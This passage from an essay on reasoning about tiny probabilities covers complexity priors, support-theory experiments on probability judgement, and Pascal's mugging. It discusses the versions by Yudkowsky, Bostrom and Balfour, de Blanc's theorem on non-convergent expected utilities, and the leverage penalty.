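Some decline of this kind is unavoidable, because only finitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of at least ε. Beyond some description length, every hypothesis must therefore fall below ε. But the probability need not halve with each additional bit, and someone could still give one long hypothesis a high probability. The halving rule is a substantive assumption about the world, which people accept because it seems to match the way science favours simple theories.

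The complexity of a hypothesis also depends on the language used to describe it. A language with a short word for the spirit would make the spirit a simple hypothesis. Translating between two suitable languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, but even 50 extra bits change a probability by a factor of about 10¹⁵. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a hypothesis, so the complexity prior is more useful as a model of reasoning than as a method for calculating credences. Because a few words can describe an enormous number of victims, the stakes can grow much faster than the prior shrinks, which is one source of the difficulty in Pascal's mugging.

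### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A person can only list the hypotheses she has thought of. If she divides all her credence among them, she gives zero to everything else, and evidence for an unfamiliar explanation will not change her mind. So she needs to keep some probability for "none of the above". In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky does this for human extinction, which could result from a known risk or from a cause that nobody foresaw.

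He also describes the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders left too little room for surprises. They included two winners of the Nobel Prize in Economics, and the fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of equity. In 1998, the markets behaved in a way that had a negligible probability under its historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. The founders later called this a "ten-sigma event", meaning a movement of ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³ under the bell-shaped normal distribution. If they had given just one chance in 10,000 to their model being badly wrong, and a 1% chance to such a movement in that case, their estimate would have been one in a million, which is 10¹⁷ times larger.

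No formula determines how large the reserve should be, and the reserve is hard to update because applying Bayes' theorem requires knowing how likely the evidence would be if the truth were something nobody has imagined. But the reserve prevents the common mistake of assuming that the last hypothesis left on the list must be true. For example, refuting 999 of the thousand religions would not prove the remaining one.

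The reserve also affects how a person should respond to a new idea. Suppose she has kept 5% for unfamiliar explanations, and somebody describes a god she has never heard of. If the description comes with no evidence, the probability she gives this god should come out of the 5% rather than add to the total, since the god was one of the possibilities she had set the 5% aside for.

### Why stated probabilities add up to more than 1

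Psychologists have found that people do not divide probability in this way. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their main prediction concerns "unpacking" a general description into a list of its parts. For example, the separate probabilities people give to death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to add up to more than the probability they give to death from natural causes.

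The theory assigns each description A a number s(A), its support, which measures how strong the evidence for A seems. A person who has to choose between A and its alternative B judges the probability of A to be

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

With only two possibilities, the judgements P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1. With more than two, the judgements can add up to more than 1 because people lump the alternatives together. Suppose there are four equally plausible possibilities, each with a support of 1. Someone who judges the first one should set it against a support of 3 for the rest, which gives 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. But if she thinks of the rest only as "something else", and this vague description has a support of 1.5, she will say 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%. If she judges each possibility this way, her four answers add up to 160%.

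Physicians produced almost exactly this total. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than ten. Exactly one of these has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. The researchers also asked medical students in Toronto about only two possibilities. Half judged the patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and half his chance of dying there, and the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. So people neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever the experimenter asks about.

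The same paper reports an experiment on "none of the above". Fifty-nine junior doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for the possible diagnoses, knowing that these should total 100%. Half of them had a list with gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category an average of 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two further diseases. They gave the three added diseases and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. The doctors already knew about the added diseases, so seeing them named should not have halved the probability of gastroenteritis.

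Unpacking also affected decisions. In another experiment, medical students considered a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although the symptoms were the same.

Some of the physicians may have assumed that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect. But they reply that this assumption should also have raised the totals when there were only two possibilities, and that the Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging other outcomes. In some non-medical experiments, the effect appeared even when people knew the question had been chosen at random.

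### Evidence that fits every suspect

Evidence that fits several rival hypotheses also tends to make people more confident in all of them. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (1997), Koehler, Brenner and Tversky asked 115 people at Stanford to estimate how likely a student was to be studying each of four social sciences. If the student had taken a statistics course, the average probabilities were 66% for economics, 41% for political science, 59% for psychology and 52% for sociology, a total of 218%. The total was 142% for a course in modern physics, which has less to do with any of the four. Only seven of the 115 people had an overall total of 100% or less.

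A second test gave people more information about one student, Lisa. The total was 138% when people knew only that she had taken a biology course on evolution. It rose to 163% when they learned that she had also taken statistics and Western civilisation, read *Time* magazine and followed the news. The added facts are about as likely for a student of any of the four subjects, so they should have left the odds between the subjects roughly unchanged and should not have increased the total.

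Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie found even larger totals in their 1985 experiments, in which people read a murder mystery and then a series of clues, and stated each suspect's probability of guilt after every clue. Readers usually changed only the probability of the suspect the clue concerned. Koehler and colleagues estimate from a graph of the results that the probabilities added up to about 150% with no incriminating clues, 250% with two and 430% with four. Even when a clue cleared one suspect completely, readers often left the other suspects' probabilities unchanged.

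Perhaps these readers just did not know that the numbers should add up to 100%. In *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes*, Van Wallendael and Hastie (1990) tried to find out whether the mistake had a cause beyond arithmetic. They told 40 students that exactly one suspect was guilty, showed all the ratings together on a screen and let the students revise them. The students could request as many clues as they needed. Half of them first learned that one suspect had an airtight alibi, which should have brought them closer to a solution. But they requested an average of 2.37 clues about each remaining suspect, compared with 1.99 for students not told of an alibi, a difference that could be due to chance. Students also fairly often accused one suspect at 90% while rating another at 80% or 85%.

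Van Wallendael and Hastie take this as evidence that people treat each suspect as a separate case instead of as one of several candidates, only one of whom can be guilty. They also consider another explanation: students who found the problem easier may have demanded more certainty before accusing anyone. This explanation is hard to dismiss because, in their second experiment, students who had read an alibi chose the expected culprit more often.

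A comparison by Koehler and colleagues supports the idea that people judge each case separately. One group estimated the probability that each of four embezzlement suspects was guilty, and another rated how suspicious each suspect seemed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities totalled 1.67 at first and 1.94 after further evidence, while the suspicion ratings totalled 1.70 and 2.10. The first group seems to have reported something close to suspicion. Evidence can make all four suspects more suspicious at the same time, but it cannot make all four more likely to be guilty, because only one of them committed the crime.

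The wording of the question can reduce the error. When the researchers asked what proportion of the social science students in a French literature course studied each subject, the answers added up to 111%, compared with 157% when they asked for the probability that an individual student studied each one. Naming the other three subjects in the question also lowered the totals, though they stayed above 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to list the alternatives in similar detail instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with "everything else".

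Support theory does not explain every result. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* reports that people judging a simulated bicycle race systematically violated the theory's assumption that the support for one hypothesis does not depend on its rivals. Unpacking can also lower a judgement if the listed examples are unusual. These experiments mostly involved three to five hypotheses with ordinary probabilities, so they don't show what total people would reach for a thousand gods. But they suggest how someone who judges each god separately could reach an impossible total without noticing.

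### Vivid details

Specific details can make the problem worse, because they make a claim easier to imagine. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the year 1983. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other group judged the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher answers. This violates the rule that two events together are never more probable than either one alone.

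In another experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights and $7.44 for cover on the entire trip, even though cover for the entire trip included everything in the other two policies.

People tend to make the opposite mistake with long lists of alternatives, underestimating the chance that at least one of them happens. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10%, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Both errors make a detailed story about one god seem more likely than it is, because the details make it more convincing and people underestimate the probability of the many alternatives.

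### Small probabilities in people's choices

Someone who judges a small probability correctly may still give it the wrong weight when making a choice. Kahneman and Tversky described this in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people make decisions under risk. As Prelec explains in *The Probability Weighting Function*, they replaced each probability p with a decision weight w(p) that is not proportional to p. A decision weight measures how much an outcome influences a choice, not the person's credence in that outcome. A person may know that a lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning and still value it as if the chance were several times greater.

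Prelec's own formula shows the size of the effect:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)ᵅ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp is its inverse and α is a number between 0 and 1 that varies between people. If α is 0.65, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 6.7%, and a chance of one in a million gets about 0.4%, which is roughly 4,000 times the actual probability. The second figure is only an extrapolation, because experimenters have mostly fitted such curves to chances between 1% and 99%.

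Kahneman and Tversky found behaviour near zero probability unstable, and concluded that people either give a very unlikely outcome too much weight or ignore it. Ignoring it has the same effect as Nicolaus Bernoulli's rule, but people do it without a principle or a consistent threshold. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse to buy flood insurance even when heavy subsidies bring the price far below its fair value. One explanation he cites is that they cannot picture a flood worse than any they have experienced. The experiments on unpacking suggest that people are more likely to consider a possibility if someone has described it, so they may give far too much weight to a god with a name and a list of demands, and none to the alternatives nobody has described.

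## Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a small payment and backs the request with an enormous promise or threat that is almost certainly false. In the original example, from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and claims to have "magic powers from outside the Matrix", meaning that our world is a computer simulation and he is in contact with whoever runs it. He threatens to use a computer outside the simulation to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets the money.

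The story contains no contradiction, so under Cromwell's rule it gets a credence above zero. It is also one of countless stories that nobody can disprove, so its credence should be extremely small. If the stranger had threatened ten people, or even ten billion, the small credence would justify ignoring him. But 3^^^^3 is so large that multiplying it by an extremely small credence hardly reduces it.

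### How large 3^^^^3 is

The computer scientist Donald Knuth invented the arrow notation. One arrow means raising a number to a power, and each further arrow means repeating the previous operation.

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, or about 7.6 trillion
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), about 7.6 trillion threes high

A tower of only four threes is 3 to the power of about 7.6 trillion, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 81 digits.

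Both 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 appear in a sequence that starts with 3, in which each later number is a tower of threes as high as the number before it. The second number is a tower of three threes, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of that many threes, which is 3^^^3. The stranger's number, 3^^^^3, is in position 3^^^3.

### Why the complexity prior doesn't help

The complexity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. This penalty seems large enough to justify dismissing the stranger's story, because a full description has to include an outer universe with its own laws, a machine of almost unlimited power and the stranger's link to it. That takes far more bits than one would guess from the English sentence.

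The number of victims, however, adds very little to the length of the description. A short program can define 3^^^^3, and the prior depends on the program's length, not on the time or memory needed to run it. If each arrow adds eight bits to the program, every extra arrow divides the prior by 256 but multiplies the number of victims by vastly more.

| Number of victims | Bits | Prior | Expected deaths |
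|---|---|---|---|
| 3^3 = 27 | 1,008 | about 10⁻³⁰³ | about 10⁻³⁰² |
| 3^^3, or 7.6 trillion | 1,016 | about 10⁻³⁰⁶ | about 10⁻²⁹³ |
| 3^^^3 | 1,024 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ | almost as hard to imagine as 3^^^3 itself |
| 3^^^^3 | 1,032 | about 10⁻³¹¹ | almost as hard to imagine as 3^^^^3 itself |

With two arrows the threat is still negligible. With three, dividing by 10³⁰⁸ removes only about 308 digits from a number that has far more than 3.6 trillion digits. Starting with a longer, less probable story wouldn't make the threat negligible either. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives practically 3^^^^3.

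Most large numbers don't have this effect. Writing a number N in binary takes about log₂ N bits, so if N has no shorter description, naming it multiplies the prior by about 2^(−log₂ N), which is 1/N. Multiplying N victims by 1/N gives 1, so the expected number of deaths doesn't grow with N. The problem comes from numbers with a simple pattern, which a program can specify in far fewer bits than they take to write out.

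In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky works out roughly how large such a number has to be. If the stranger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), a listener can reply that his story takes more than 332 bits to describe. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of lives saved is then below one. If the stranger offers a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), the story would have to take more than a googol bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no one could seriously claim that it is that complicated.

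One might penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computing. Yudkowsky worries that this would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computing. Another response is that paying might be as likely to cause the killings as to prevent them. But unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, their difference is still multiplied by 3^^^^3.

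### A program that would take the threat seriously

Yudkowsky was thinking about how to design an artificial reasoner. He expected most people to laugh at the stranger and take him for a philosopher trying to make a quick profit. But a program that assigned every hypothesis a complexity prior and maximised expected utility could only reject the result as absurd if its programmers had given it some way of recognising absurdity. If someone tried the mugging on this program as a joke, the tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives could outweigh everything else in its calculations, including the survival of the Earth.

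Nobody can calculate the complexity prior exactly, but a program could have the same fault if it approximated the prior instead of just calling probabilities "large" or "small".

Yudkowsky was more willing to doubt his understanding of rationality than to hand over five dollars, so his mind evidently didn't follow this rule, but he couldn't say what rule it did follow. Perhaps he resisted arguments that anyone could make, disliked plans that would most likely end in a loss, or ignored very small probabilities. A programmer needs an exact rule, even though a person can refuse to pay without knowing one. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Peter de Blanc and two others in 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, so he put it to his readers.

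### De Blanc's theorem

The difficulty arises even without a stranger making threats. To calculate the expected utility of getting out of bed, an agent has to consider every hypothesis about what might follow, including some in which getting up affects 3^^4 people, or 3^^5, and so on. Yudkowsky contrasts this with predicting an event such as rain. Each hypothesis gives rain a probability of at most 1, so hypotheses with tiny priors can add only tiny amounts to the overall probability of rain. If utilities have no upper limit, hypotheses with smaller and smaller priors can contribute more and more to expected utility.

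The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a precise version of this. His agent enters whole numbers into an unknown environment, which returns other whole numbers. It has already tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one, k. The expected utility of k is

EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

The sum runs over the agent's hypotheses f about how the environment turns inputs into outputs. The probability of each hypothesis is p(f), and U(f(k)) is the utility of the output it predicts for k. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

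- The hypotheses include every computable function, meaning every function that some program can calculate, that fits the outputs seen so far.
- Each of these has a probability above zero. There is also a program that can take any such function's place in a list of all programs and calculate a number above zero that its probability never falls below.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value (its size, ignoring any minus sign) is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a program can calculate.

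Under these assumptions, the sum does not converge for any new input the agent considers. Therefore, if a program can calculate the agent's utilities, the expected utilities are well defined only if the utilities have upper and lower limits.

The proof compares how quickly utilities can grow with how quickly probabilities can shrink. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs in the list produces for k, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay at or above B forever. If one did, someone could write a program that finds its own place n in the list, calculates a number larger than B(n) and outputs it. This is a contradiction, because B(n) is at least as large as the program's output.

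For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen and predicts an output whose utility is at least as large as the record in absolute value. By the second assumption, 1/p(f) for these hypotheses stays below a computable function of their place in the list. B exceeds any such function infinitely often, so infinitely many of the hypotheses have utilities of at least 1/p(f) in absolute value. Each of these adds a term of absolute value at least 1/p(f) × p(f) = 1 to the sum, so the sum cannot converge.

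This is a more serious problem than having to pay the stranger. A rule that requires the agent to pay at least gives an answer, but if neither paying nor refusing has a well-defined expected utility, the rule cannot compare them. The sum in the St Petersburg game also does not converge, but that results from the terms of one bet, whereas de Blanc's agent has the problem with every input it hasn't tried.

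Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and chooses between policies, or complete plans of action. If the agent's utility is unbounded both above and below, in a way that a program can detect, every policy has an undefined expected utility. De Blanc mentions AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal artificial agent, as one that compares policies by their expected utility.

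De Blanc assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives. He admits that this is questionable, and compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and not about the family itself. The theorem does not cover agents that care about the outside world, although he thinks a similar argument might work for some of them. It also does not cover agents that ignore some computable environments or have utilities that no program can calculate. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a utility function with an upper and a lower limit.

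### A wallet for 1,000 quadrillion happy days

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more than its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal still refuses. He doubts that the mugger has that much money, so he thinks the larger promise is less likely to be kept.

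The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can provide any finite amount of money or happiness. Pascal gives a credence of one in a quadrillion to these powers. He gives one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, to the mugger having them and also keeping any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. He values the wallet at one happy day, which Bostrom calls 1 Util. Ten quadrillion happy days would make a fair exchange, but the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

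10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils

Pascal tells the mugger that his utility function is unbounded and that he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. Pascal cannot find a mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

Pascal loses the argument when he gives a single credence for all promises before hearing the mugger's offer. If that credence is p, the mugger only has to offer more than 1/p happy days. Pascal could have said that his credence would fall as the promise grew, as it did when the mugger offered money. But he would then need a reason why a magician with unlimited powers should be less likely to keep larger promises.

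Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small. He would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ probability of having such powers, and a complexity prior can easily assign a probability that low. His criticism of the figures is fair, but Bostrom's argument doesn't use a complexity prior. If Pascal had named a smaller credence and applied it to every promise, the mugger could have offered a larger reward.

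Towards the end, Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". The mugging therefore avoids several objections to Pascal's wager. One is that someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite expected utility is still infinite, so believing has no higher expected utility than tossing the coin. In the mugging, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay reduces the expected gain from 99 Utils to 49.5, so paying outright is better.

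Infinite utility also behaves unlike an ordinary quantity. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* quotes Pascal's remark that adding one to infinity makes no difference. Any chance of an infinitely good reward, however small, is better than any finite good. This violates Continuity, one of the four conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The mugger's promise doesn't violate Continuity, because a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth only a tenth of a Util, less than the wallet.

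Some mathematicians and philosophers try to repair the infinite version instead. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses a number system with infinities of different sizes, such as ω. If an eternity in heaven is worth kω, a probability p of it is worth p × kω, so halving the probability halves the value. But some comparisons between infinite values still violate Continuity. Bostrom's argument avoids this dispute, since even someone who rejects infinite values has to explain why Pascal shouldn't pay the mugger.

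### Planning for mistakes

Perhaps Pascal should distrust his estimate of such a small probability. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) examines this idea in a sequel, where Pascal's friend Arnauld helps him plan for the next mugger. They first suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability. Pascal cannot tell which kind he has met, so his estimate is no better than a guess. The true average probability across all muggers is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

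Suppose each mugger offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 Utils if Pascal's estimate were right. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which are really worth about 0.75 Utils, so Pascal should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are really worth more than 7,500 Utils, so Pascal should accept. Planning for mistakes therefore makes Pascal pay only the mugger who seems less honest.

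In a more realistic version, Pascal's estimates are somewhat informative but often wrong by several orders of magnitude. If he estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should reduce it by a factor of 225. He would then refuse an offer that seems worth 100 times his wallet, but accept one that seems worth 1,000 times his wallet. Larger errors would require a larger reduction, but it would always be finite, so he would still hand over his wallet if the mugger offered enough.

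### A pint of beer and ten quadrillion lives

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the magic with ordinary facts and a far-fetched story. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the vaccine in time.

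The descendant gives a credence of one in a billion to the plague and, if the plague is real, one in a million to the rest of the story. Together these make 10⁻¹⁵. The stakes come from published work on the long-term future. The Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could live on it. The expected value of buying the pint is

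10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

The descendant objects that humanity will probably die out early anyway, and puts the chance of this at 99%. The mugger therefore divides the expected value by 100, which leaves 0.1 lives. At 20,000 days per life, this is 2,000 days of life for the price of a pint. (The dialogue gives 200, an arithmetical slip.)

The mugger then warns his victim that tiny chances of affecting humanity's future will now govern his every decision. Driving to one grocery shop might take him past a diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The victim invents an equally elaborate story in favour of that shop, whose soothing blue branding might calm a future political leader. The mugger replies that the two stories are unlikely to be exactly equally probable, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference is enough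 to determine where he should shop.

Balfour's stakes are easier to believe in than the magician's, but they are limited, because the mugger cannot promise more future people than the Earth can support. A low enough credence therefore defeats him. If the descendant had given the whole story a credence of 10⁻²⁴, the pint would have been worth about 17 seconds of life, even without the chance of early extinction. The dialogue does not show that 10⁻¹⁵ is a better estimate than 10⁻²⁴. The descendant makes up both figures on the spot, and "one in a million" is a very high credence for a story about a brewery's electricity bill.

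### Strict and loose uses of the name

In Yudkowsky's strict sense, a Pascal's mugging needs stakes that grow faster than the complexity prior shrinks, as they do with 3^^^^3 lives. Balfour's case doesn't meet this condition, because 54 bits of description would be enough to reduce the expected number of lives saved below one. Philosophers also use the name for cases like Bostrom's, in which a finite reward is large enough to make up for a tiny credence, whether or not that credence comes from a complexity prior.

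Many people use the name still more loosely, for any argument that appeals to very high stakes. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that it had come to mean the feeling of being mugged that some people get from a high-stakes charitable appeal, and said this made him regret inventing the name. He pointed out that high stakes don't make a probability low. He also argued that choices affecting no more than the visible universe, with its 10⁸⁰ atoms, don't cause the problem he had in mind.

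Bram Cohen, in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, uses the name in this loose way for warnings that AI will destroy humanity. His main objection is that these warnings are speculation, and that people could tell equally plausible stories in which AI brings about a utopia and we should hurry to build it. This objection is about the evidence for the warnings, and would be just as relevant if far less were at stake.

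Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that whether an offer is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that your own action changes the outcome. A high probability of AI catastrophe is therefore not enough to rule out a mugging, though a common reply assumes that it is. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by thought in exchange for your wallet. The offer is a mugging even though a collision is quite likely, because handing over your wallet is almost certain to make no difference. Thornley thinks that the probability of making a difference to AI risk is large enough to take seriously, because many people are only a few acquaintances away from those who run the laboratories and governments.

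A commenter on Thornley's post defends the common reply. In his experience, people usually give it when someone grants that society could reduce the risk but doubts that the risk is large enough to justify the effort. Pointing to a high probability of catastrophe does answer that doubt, but an individual can't infer from that probability how likely she is to make a difference.

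## Whether larger claims deserve smaller probabilities

Bostrom's mugger wins by raising his offer while Pascal's credence stays the same. If Pascal trusted him less with every extra day he promised, the mugger might never make an offer worth accepting. Several proposed solutions to Pascal's mugging work this way, keeping the rule of maximising expected value but changing the probabilities.

If a stranger promises to save N lives, the listener's credence in the promise must fall at least as fast as 1/N to keep the expected number of lives saved bounded. With a credence of 1/√N, the expected number is N × 1/√N = √N, which grows without limit as N grows. With 1/N it is 1, however large N is, and with 1/N² it shrinks as N grows. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* proposes a prior that falls as 1/N, to limit how much an agent can lose.

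Such a prior is harder to justify, since events do not become rarer just because they would be worse. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* points out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and could not assume this was improbable just because it would be so deadly.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. Imagine a world of N people in which exactly one person has power over all the rest. Someone who knows only that she lives in this world, and not which person she is, has a 1/N chance of being the one with the power. If q is her credence that there is such a world at all, then

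P(there is such a world and she has the power) = q × 1/N

expected number of lives in her hands = q × 1/N × N = q

N cancels out, and since q cannot exceed 1, the expected number of lives is never more than one. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong adds that the penalty applies only if the other people cannot affect her in the same way. If everyone had a button that could kill everyone else, having one would not be unusual, and the penalty would not apply.

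Yudkowsky named this the "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he also relaxed the assumption that only one person has the power. He allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events to settle any one person's fate. A population of M people therefore contains at most M × 10 × 10 = 100M pairs of a person and someone responsible for their fate. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100M/X people can have that much power. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/X. This argument works for any finite population but not for an infinite one, and Yudkowsky suspects that the infinity is the source of the problem.

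The penalty applies to claims that one person has power over a huge number of others, not to every claim involving a huge number. A person can be confident that 3^^^^3 people exist, as long as she doubts that their lives depend on her.

But the argument only counts people, and a mugger could instead threaten to burn 3^^^^3 paintings. Paintings don't make decisions, so their number isn't evidence of how rare it is to have power over them. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, which involves only one person. Yudkowsky's more abstract version counts points in a network of causes, which could include paintings and days, but it is less clear why Pascal should reason as if he could have been a painting.

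### Disbelieving a hole in the sky

Yudkowsky mainly worried that the penalty might make someone unable to learn. In his story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the listener refuses because she puts the probability at about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The listener still refuses, because she can now believe that he has extraordinary powers but not that her five dollars will save a googolplex lives.

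Her arithmetic is correct. Reaching even odds from one in a googolplex takes about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. If her eyes send her brain a million useful bits a second, she will receive about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century. The chance that her neurons randomly rearranged themselves and produced the whole experience is also far greater than one in a googolplex. In practice, her credence is as immovable as a credence of zero. "Muggle" is the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

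In a second story, which involves no magic, a physicist discovers simple equations that account for dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive today can affect whether any of them exist. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty must therefore reject the equations, no matter how well they fit the data. This is the more serious objection, because physicists sometimes discover surprising laws, and the number of people who might benefit is no evidence against an equation.

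### Replies to the Muggle problem

The penalty causes no such trouble for a universe of the size astronomers observe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have lived on Earth. Allowing ten decisive events for each life, the prior probability of being one of those people is

10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

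Overcoming this penalty takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room supplies more than enough. If things are as they seem, only about 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ centuries contain experiences like that. Someone who thinks she is one of 10,000 people whose work will save the galaxies needs evidence only 10⁷ times stronger. So the penalty doesn't justify dismissing every claim to importance as a delusion, but a person's experiences must be as rare as the power she thinks she has. They cannot be rare enough for power over 3^^^^3 people, because in a population that large, far more people would hallucinate the scene than live through it.

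Even when the credence stays tiny, evidence can change what the listener does. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest. Her credence rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

10⁹/N × N = 10⁹

She should now pay, and would have the same reason to pay if he had named an even larger number, because her actions depend on the strength of the evidence and not on the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, since she hands over the money while still practically certain that it will do no good. Similarly, the physicist's colleague can work to protect the future that the equations predict, but he still has to say that the equations don't apply to him.

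If Yudkowsky gave something a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to 1, Bayes' theorem would put him at 10⁻⁹⁰. He would instead question both numbers and conclude that his prior was wrong, because someone with well-calibrated credences should hardly ever be that surprised. The mugger in his dialogue replies that if a hole in the sky would convince Yudkowsky, his present credence cannot be as low as he claims, since no human experience could favour a hypothesis by more than about 10 to the power 10²⁶. A credence of 1 divided by that number would more than justify paying to save 3^^^3 lives.

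Yudkowsky admits that he is being inconsistent, but argues that nobody with limited computing power can avoid it. A mathematician may give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see an intermediate result that makes the theorem obvious and raise it to over 90%. Her axioms already implied the theorem, but she hadn't worked that out. Similarly, seeing the sky split open, unlike imagining it, could show Yudkowsky that he had miscalculated his prior. This is a sensible account of how people correct their mistakes, but it gives no rule for when to throw out a prior, and Yudkowsky concedes that this part is underspecified.

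Another option is to accept some stubbornness and be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this on the grounds that keeping one's wallet is obviously not irrational. It grants that a prior penalising large utilities could still lead someone to take some long-shot gambles.

### Why the leverage penalty needs a complexity prior

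A credence of exactly 1/N gives the mugger's offer an expected benefit of one life for five dollars, which is a very good price. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the listener asks for N/500 lives for a penny instead, and the stranger agrees. Her credence in this smaller promise is 500/N, so the expected benefit is still one life, and she pays the penny.

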